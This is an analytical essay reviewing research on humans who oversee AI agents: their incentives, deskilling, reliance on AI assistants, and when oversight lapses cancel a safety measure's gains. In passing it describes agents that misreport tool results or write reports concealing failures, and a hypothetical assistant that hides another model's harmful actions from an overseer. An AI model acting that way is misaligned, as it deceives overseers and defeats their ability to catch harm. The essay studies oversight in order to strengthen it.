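Blame motivates overseers to check carefully only if careful checking lowers their risk of being blamed. When they can't see the evidence they need, or cases arrive too fast to read, that risk stays the same however hard they try. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that people become less motivated and feel less responsible when they feel they have lost control over the outcome. Overseers may then put their effort into protecting themselves, for example by refusing anything unusual or by not reporting a near miss that the developer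 needed to know about.

Blaming the overseer also weakens everyone else's incentives. A developer who expects the approver to answer for failures has less reason to improve the classifier or make prompts easier to understand. The developer becomes another party who, as in the earlier example, doesn't bear the full consequences of a miss. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning and past accidents. An experiment that varied who took the blame would be much better evidence of how overseers respond.

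### What happens when people are paid to check

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions support part of the economic argument. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. Suppose a correct answer earns $6, a wrong one costs $4, and the effort of working independently is valued at $1. Someone who would be right 90% of the time should accept the AI's answer whenever it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If that chance is between 80% and 90%, doing the work would be more accurate, but the improvement is worth less than the effort.

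In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. The other two groups earned 3p, plus a bonus for correct answers that they chose to work out themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3p bonus on every image, while the other could earn a 6p bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payout was the same for everyone.

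| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Average images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer themselves, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses clearly changed what people did. With the targeted bonus, participants put more effort into the images that carried it, accepting the AI's answer on only about 10% of those images, compared with 45% of the others.

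Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant overall differences in accuracy, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with 60 people in a group. The larger gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising and fits their theory, but it also needs to be confirmed in a bigger experiment.

Some participants also gamed the bonus on every image, saying they chose to answer an image themselves just to collect it, even when they agreed with the AI. The 45% figure probably overstates how common this was, because it also counts people who honestly worked out an answer and agreed with the AI. Still, the gaming shows the danger of paying for the appearance of independent work. A company that rewarded reviewers for every comment could likewise get comments written only for the reward.

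*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a similarly weak effect on accuracy. Paying raters a bonus for correct judgements did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. The bonus appeared to help on harder examples, but that result only just reached statistical significance. The paper also cites earlier work in which higher rewards reduced over-reliance on AI.

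These results suggest that the models describe effort better than they describe its effects. Yin and colleagues assume that full effort catches every error, but people can stare at a distorted image for a long time without recognising it. Paying overseers more can't produce a high catch rate if they don't know what to look for. People can also rely too little on the AI. In a study that Moehring described to Wharton, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

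These experiments also do not test the paradox's central prediction. Holstein and colleagues deliberately included many images on which people do better than the AI, so its errors were common. To test the prediction, researchers would have to lower the AI's error rate while keeping the pay scheme and the cases as similar as possible, then measure how much more money it takes to keep people checking.

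### Should a company choose a less reliable AI?

Economists had considered this possibility before Bastani and Cachon. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans asked whether a company should let a person or an AI make the final decision. The AI's choices may serve the company better, but a person has to make an effort to learn which option is best, and has little reason to do so if the AI will usually decide anyway. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says people in this position "fall asleep at the wheel". Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a company that needs the person's effort is more likely to leave that person in charge and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

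Authority is the incentive here, as pay is in the contracting paradox. A person who will make the final choice benefits from knowing more, even without a bonus. The same should apply to overseers of AI agents. A reviewer whose objections management routinely overrules will soon stop looking for reasons to object.

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains two of the model's stranger results. If the AI is in charge, a company may do best with one that makes bad decisions often enough to keep the people working with it alert. If a person is in charge but has little reason to work hard, the company may prefer an AI whose suggestions that person dislikes, because the person will then gather evidence to justify a different choice.

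An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gives this some support. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

Even so, this is a poor argument for making an AI agent less safe, because a very reliable AI can still be much better than an unreliable one. In the earlier example where the customer bore half the harm, an AI with a 20% error rate had a lower total cost than one with a 10% error rate. But an AI with an error rate below about 6.7% had a lower total cost than the 20% one, even though the overseer hardly checked it.

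Planted errors can also keep people alert with less harm than real ones. Suppose an AI makes real errors in 5% of cases and the company pays $10 for each error caught. The overseer's effort is 0.5, the same as with a 5% planting rate, but half of the AI's errors get through and do harm.

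## Whether overseers keep the skills they need

Paying overseers to check does little good if they can't recognise errors. They learn to do this mostly through their work, so a safety measure that changes the work also changes what they learn.

An overseer can lack the knowledge to judge a case for several reasons. One is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A newcomer who has always had AI to do the work may never acquire the ability. Skilled people can also lose what psychologists call *situation awareness*, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. A senior engineer who comes back from lunch to find an agent 200 steps into moving a database still has their skill but very little situation awareness.

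| Problem | How quickly it develops | Who is most at risk | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Probably over months or years | Experienced people who have stopped doing the task | Regular practice |
| Never acquiring the skill | Throughout someone's training | Beginners, and experts who meet an unfamiliar tool | Learning to do the task before handing it over |
| Loss of situation awareness | Within minutes | Anyone who stops following the system | A clear record of what the system did, and time to read it |

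These remedies can't replace one another. An engineer can't learn from a training course which tables the agent has already changed, and a beginner who can't read a log gets no use from even a perfect one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who reads only the plan doesn't know what the agent has done since.

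### What routine cases teach

A measure that handles routine cases and leaves overseers the interesting ones may weaken their skills, because people need easy cases to learn how to judge hard ones. Someone who has read a thousand ordinary deletion commands knows what a normal one looks like, and may notice when the next one would delete files outside the project folder.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, an automated reviewer cut the requests that reached people from 720 to three. At that rate, a user would see 720 requests only after 2.4 million actions, and hardly any would be ordinary. The loss of practice is probably smaller than the drop in requests, since people who approve requests without reading them don't learn much from them.

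Small failures are also useful practice, as an experiment with programmers suggests.

### Learning to program with an AI's help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio, without AI, that tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts, skills that Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI-written code.

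The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available points (the paper reports 17%). If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think these errors taught people how to debug. They had not planned to compare types of question, so this explanation still needs testing. If they are right, a measure that prevents small, harmless failures also removes chances to learn how a system fails.

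How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants had it write everything, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code, and were the slowest, at 31 minutes, with the lowest score, 24%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more able to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of AI as causal and the differences between approaches as only descriptive.

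The experiment took about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and did not need to know Trio for a job. They used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with coding agents, which leave even less for the user to do, but they did not test one.

Most of the other trials had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The same review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result, in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained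 were mainly those who had asked for explanations, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. Whether AI helps or harms learning may depend on whether people still do the thinking themselves.

People's work with AI is also an unreliable measure of how much they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI systematically overstated how well they would do without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A manager who judges a junior reviewer by AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well the reviewer would do alone.

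### Do experienced people lose their skills?

Shen and Tamkin's participants had never had the skill being tested, so they couldn't lose it. The best-known evidence about skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

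Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the days on which doctors used it were chosen at random. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The margin of error for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

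The centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking for adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference could be chance, but it may be a sign that something besides dependence on AI lowered the detection rate.

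"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for what happened. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They seem unlikely to have forgotten, in three months, a skill they were still using regularly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. That would be a change in effort, which more practice might not reverse.

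*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

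| Doctors | When researchers measured unaided detection again | Before AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | While doctors still used AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | After doctors stopped using AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | After doctors stopped using AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly, and the apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once people stop using AI. That is possible, but their results don't rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less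 experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre in Japan with AI in half of its examination rooms and found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out a more worrying result in the same data: doctors working without AI found 31 invasive cancers, while those working with it found 16 in a group of the same size. Henry and East suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers are small and that the patients may have differed in ways the matching missed. Even if Okumura is right, the objection shows a weakness in how these studies measure skill.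 A doctor's detection rate could hold steady while they became worse at finding the growths that matter most, and the same could happen to a code reviewer whose employer counts the errors they catch.

The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this loss only in the Polish study.

### Which skills fade

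Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, on ordinary and unusual flights with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots had lost proficiency in some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

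Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last once learned well, as with riding a bike, while cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation. But *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach, concluded that automation erodes fine hand control.

The discouraging part matters more for overseers of AI, because nearly all of their work is thinking. When a pilot's map display fails, the pilot stays aware of the situation by keeping track of position without it, so losing that skill can make it harder to catch up with events. Similarly, an engineer who has got out of the habit of reading logs will take longer to work out what an agent did while they were away.

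### Does an overseer need to be able to do the task?

All of these studies are about people who used automation to do their own job. Pilots are most like overseers, since much of their work is supervising the autopilot, but Casner and colleagues studied how well they flew without it. None of the studies measured how many of an AI's mistakes people caught. Overseers might lose less skill than these people did, because reviewing is a kind of practice, or more, because some overseers never do the task themselves.

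Overseers may not need to be able to do the work they review. People can often judge work they couldn't produce, as restaurant critics do. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI writes more code, while reading code and finding errors will remain important. But reviewers who don't understand the task will miss some errors. To notice that a program ignores refunds, a reviewer has to know how refunds should affect the total. In the earlier experiment with hidden defects, experience with AI agents didn't make up for not knowing how to program.

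Overseers also need skills that the task doesn't teach, because AI systems make some mistakes that human colleagues rarely make. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, misreport what a real tool returned, or write reports that conceal a failure. A good programmer who is used to honest colleagues may believe such a report. An overseer has to learn to compare the agent's reports with the raw logs and to recognise which kinds of claim the agent tends to get wrong.

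So most overseers probably need both kinds of skill, but the two go out of date at different speeds. Knowledge of how databases work stays useful for years, while knowledge of how a particular agent fails may be useless after the next round of safety training. A company that trains reviewers only to spot the agent's known mistakes will have to keep retraining them, and those reviewers will be poorly prepared for new ones.

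### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have long given up skills when machines took over the work, and often they were right to. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let professionals stop doing raw calculations and spend their time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

AI can be worth using even if it weakens unaided performance. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection rose by four percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. Suppose AI raises detection by four points when it is on and, as the Polish study would imply, lowers it by six when it is off. Patients as a whole would still be better off if doctors used AI in more than 60% of examinations.

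This argument works best when AI is nearly always available and people can easily see when it is wrong. Overseers need their unaided skill even while the AI is running, because they use it to catch the AI's mistakes. The skills worth protecting are therefore the ones an overseer would need if the AI were wrong or unavailable. For example, a programmer can safely forget where the brackets go, because the computer will report a missing one, but still needs to know how to tell whether a backup works.

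### Practice, drills and rotation

**Unassisted practice.** The simplest way to keep a skill is to switch the AI off now and then. On those days, patients and others who depend on the work lose whatever help the AI would have given. Unassisted practice also may not be enough, since the doctors in the Polish study had regular AI-free days and detected fewer adenomas on them.

A company could let overseers of AI agents practise more safely by hiding an automated reviewer's verdict until they have decided. The overseers would judge ordinary cases unaided and get immediate feedback, and the reviewer would still block dangerous actions, even ones they had approved. This would take more time, because somebody would have to read cases that the reviewer could have handled alone.

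Practice also becomes harder to justify as safety improves. Suppose a reviewer sees 10,000 cases a year, of which 0.2% are harmful, and spends 48 hours of that year on practice at $60 an hour. If practice raises their catch rate from 40% to 60%, they stop four more harmful cases, at a cost of $720 each. If a safety measure then cuts the harmful share to 0.02%, the same practice costs $7,200 for each additional harmful case stopped. That may still be worth paying if a miss could destroy a customer's data, but a manager looking for savings will find practice easy to cut.

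For beginners, the aim is to acquire the skill. They could do some tasks themselves before they review an agent's work, or use AI for explanations and write the code themselves. Shen and Tamkin point to learning modes in ChatGPT and Claude Code that are meant to support this. In their experiment, people who asked only about concepts took about 13% longer than people who delegated everything. That seems a modest amount of extra time, but the estimate is very rough because the two groups had only eleven people combined.

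**Simulator drills.** A drill can expose people to more serious failures in an afternoon than they would meet in years of work, without putting anyone at risk. Casner's results suggest that drills should concentrate on thinking. An agent's overseer could be given the log of a real incident, without the agent's own summary, and asked to work out what went wrong and what to do next. This would exercise their knowledge of the task and their ability to diagnose AI failures and regain situation awareness. Drills are expensive to build, and they go out of date as agents change. People in a drill also know that something is about to go wrong, so doing well in one doesn't show that they would notice the same failure during normal work.

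**Rotation.** To protect their skills, overseers can rotate every few weeks or months between overseeing an agent and doing the work themselves. Rotation to protect attention is much faster, with people changing places after hours or less. Overseers return from the slower rotation with recent experience of the task, and the team doesn't depend on one person who understands the system. But the company has to pay for work that an agent could do more cheaply, and overseers who are away for a month may miss changes in how the agent behaves. There also has to be enough real work for people to do. If agents already do all the routine programming, the remaining tasks may be too difficult for the junior staff who most need the practice, so the company would have to reserve some easy ones for them.

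## What AI assistance does to an overseer's judgement

Practice and training take months to improve an overseer's judgement, but an AI assistant can help immediately. It can rate a case, point out errors, explain a verdict or set out the arguments on both sides. With this help, a programmer can check code they couldn't have judged alone, such as code that uses a library they have never used. But the assistant may also change what the programmer thinks, and an overseer who adopts its verdict without judging the case themselves no longer provides a separate check.

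### Why independence matters

Suppose an assistant and an overseer each miss 20% of harmful cases, and either can stop a case by objecting. Only 4% of harmful cases (20% of 20%) get through if their misses are independent, but 20% get through if they miss exactly the same cases, which is no better than having one checker.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share m of harmful cases, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the share that both miss is

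m² + φm(1 − m).

Assistance can therefore help an overseer catch more harmful cases while increasing the share that both the overseer and the assistant miss. Suppose the assistant's help cuts the share of harmful cases the overseer misses from 20% to 15%, but the assistant misses all of those remaining cases too. The overseer does better in a test, but the share that both miss rises from 4% to 15%.

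In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much the real errors of people and AI models overlap. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting a model's lies and recognising unsafe plans for an agent. The correlation was 0.41 between the errors of people and an AI model, and 0.60 between those of two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If those correlations applied to two checkers who each miss 20% of problems, about 11% would get past both a person and a model, and about 14% would get past two models. People seem to add something that a second AI doesn't, even when the second AI comes from another company.

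### AI critics of code

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the typical reviewer had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

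The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors started from the critic's draft, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

The contractors seem to have mainly filtered out false alarms. Suppose a critic finds 70 of 100 bugs and reports 40 more that don't exist. A person who deletes 30 of the false reports raises the share of real ones from 64% to 88%, which saves the programmer a lot of wasted effort. But the 30 bugs the critic missed remain. If the person had first read the code without the critic and caught half of all the bugs, including half of those the critic missed, only 15 would remain.

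### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind paper that found little benefit from paying raters a bonus, was mainly about how to combine people's judgements with an AI's. The task was to label 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

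The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

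The gain is small partly because people decided only 15% of the sentences. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. No person sees those 125 errors, so even perfect human raters would raise overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

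### Showing people evidence or a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a different group of about 72 people for each. These are the results for the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
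|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper doesn't state the 45% figure in its text, but it follows from the other numbers. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Neither repeated on-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken nor a bonus for accuracy prevented this.

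Showing a verdict with a confidence score also made people rely too much on wrong verdicts. The effect was not statistically significant when people saw the verdict on its own or saw no verdict.

Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. But every kind of help made people slower, so an overseer with a long queue might not have time to use it.

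The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested nine kinds of help, and even if none of them worked, there was nearly a one in five chance that at least one would produce a result this strong. In a larger test with 264 people, quotations raised the combined accuracy of people and AI from 89.3% to 91.3%. But these people could have taken part in the earlier experiments, and practice may explain much of the gain. In a later round, practised raters with no help judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individuals in the larger quotation test.

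In that later round, quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing everything, including the verdicts and confidence score, reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The evidence against showing verdicts on doubtful cases is therefore stronger than the evidence for showing quotations. An assistant that helps beginners may also need to be changed or removed as they improve.

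### Harder tasks and newer models

Rishub Jain, one of the DeepMind paper's two first authors, led two follow-up studies with other collaborators in 2026. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former members of the DeepMind team founded to continue this research. The follow-ups are not fully independent replications, but their results are easier to believe because they were mostly unfavorable to the approach he advocates.

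Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people. Some saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with an explanation of each, before answering questions on which the model had low confidence. They answered 38.3% correctly, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. The gain from help was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant. People mostly improved by adopting the AI's correct answers, with little sign that they got better at catching its mistakes.

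Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into parts and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This helped with some reading and factual questions but did not improve accuracy on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suggest the AI asked about the subject of the conversation instead of whether someone in it was being deceptive. An assistant can therefore direct an overseer's attention to the wrong question even when it gives no wrong answers.

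Shi and colleagues changed the AI assistance to discourage people from deferring to it. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no confidence score. In a separate condition, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. The researchers took the majority vote of three people on each item.

| Help | Overall human accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where that AI model was wrong, without and with help |
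|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Parts of the task from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people were slightly more accurate overall but corrected about two fifths fewer of its errors. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

The same problem is clearer in agent safety. Without help, people recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's possible answers and 84.9% with Gemini's parts, while people became better at recognising safe plans. The help seems to have reduced both false alarms and correct detections, as would happen if people became less willing to object. If most plans are safe, overall accuracy could rise even as people miss more unsafe ones.

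Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the help may have caused part of the difference. The assistants also couldn't search the web, but the models in the comparison could on two of the factual tests. Still, the drop in corrections appeared with both kinds of help, and it fits the DeepMind results.

One remedy would be to keep people's unaided answers and choose between them and the AI's, but those answers are of limited use if nobody can tell when to follow them. A perfect chooser would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better source.

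### Debate between models

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and an overseer decides which is right. An overseer who wouldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it when the opposing model points it out. Debate should also discourage deference, because the overseer can't agree with both models.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants, on whether debate helps people correct their judgements. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI argued for one of the statements, which could be true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

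The debate group improved, but it started well below the 50% that guessing would produce and finished not far above it. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a single adviser.

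Carro and colleagues also had people discuss a debate in small groups after judging it separately. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When three copies of an AI model served as judges and had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Collecting separate votes seems at least as good as discussion, and it avoids the risk that everyone adopts the same error.

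In DeepMind's experiment, people who were shown a debate had an accuracy of 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, although the difference from getting no help was not statistically significant. They did not rely more on wrong verdicts, but they also did no better when the AI's usual verdict was right. They may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help.

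The results may differ because some judges could find out more for themselves than others. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that debate has helped in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people similarly judged claims about COVID-19 without the scientific articles behind them. DeepMind's raters, by contrast, could search the web. An overseer who can open an agent's logs is more like those raters, and may learn more from reading the logs than from two models arguing about them.

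### Giving overseers something to check

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites several studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on incorrect recommendations. It also cites work in which evidence that people could check reduced this reliance.

One AI assistant is designed for courts that review default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. It recommends whether to treat each legal requirement as met and links to the relevant quotations or tables in the original files. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who didn't.

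This result suggests that a verdict can be useful when the overseer can compare it with a document the AI didn't write. But the trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it doesn't show how much the links contributed. The students also had more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case and might not open every link. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

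Displayed reasoning is weaker evidence because the model that made the decision also wrote the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A record of the commands the agent ran doesn't have this problem if other software keeps the record.

The most independent forms of help are original documents, logs and the results of tests the overseer has chosen. Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's should also help preserve independence, though Shi and colleagues proposed this without testing it. Even real quotations are only partly independent if the assistant selects them, since it may leave out the one that would have changed the overseer's mind.

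### When the assistant shares the model's weaknesses

An assistant is probably least independent when it is built from the same model as the system it checks. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained model, and DeepMind used a Gemini model to check sentences from Gemini. If a model writes faulty code because it uses a library incorrectly, a critic built from the same model may repeat the mistake and approve the code, and an overseer who doesn't know the library has no way to notice the error.

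OpenAI's tests could easily have missed this problem. People had inserted the bugs in one test set, so those bugs did not come from gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge. The other set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, but only ones that a person had already found. Bugs that both the model and people tend to overlook would be missing from both sets.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 guided people in researching claims that GPT-4 itself had made. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who have already seen answers from an AI that is usually right. But the experiment compared GPT-4's guidance with no guidance, so it can't show whether another model would have helped more.

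To find out, researchers would have to give overseers real errors from one model and vary whether they had an assistant based on that model, an assistant based on another model, or no assistant. They would also need to include errors that people usually miss, which requires another way to establish the right answer. The correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that using another company's model would solve only part of the problem.

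The mistakes in these experiments also came from assistants that were trying to help, except where researchers had assigned a debater or adviser a false position. An assistant that had learned to conceal another model's failures could do more damage, for instance by showing the overseer real log entries that make a harmful action look routine and leaving out the rest.

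## When changes in oversight cancel the safety gain

A safety measure leaves fewer harmful cases for an overseer to catch, but an overseer who skims, tires, defers to an assistant or forgets how to do the task will miss a larger share of them. If the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of harmful cases shrinks, more harmful cases get through than before and people end up less safe.

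### Partial loss, full cancellation and backfire

Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of cases that are harmful before and after a safety measure. Let m₀ and m₁ be the overseer's miss rates, meaning one minus the catch rate. The developer expects the residual failure rate to fall from p₀m₀ to p₁m₀, but it actually moves to p₁m₁. As a share of the expected benefit, the behavioural offset is

p₁(m₁ − m₀) / [m₀(p₀ − p₁)].

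When changes in oversight offset between zero and 100% of the safety gain, the measure still helps, but less than the developer promised. At 100%, as much harm gets through as before. Above 100%, people would have been safer without the measure. The offset is negative if overseers improve and add to the benefit.

A measure backfires when

p₁m₁ > p₀m₀.

If a safety measure makes harmful cases ten times rarer, more of them will get past the overseer than before only if the miss rate rises more than tenfold. A miss rate can't go above 100%, so this is possible only if the overseer used to miss less than a tenth of harmful cases. For a measure that halves the number of harmful cases, the limit is half.

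Suppose a developer cuts the share of an agent's actions that are harmful from 1% to 0.1%, and the overseer then stops checking altogether:

| Catch rate before | Residual rate before | Residual rate the developer expects | Actual residual rate | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 211% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 13.6% | 0.864% | 0.086% | 0.1% | 2% |

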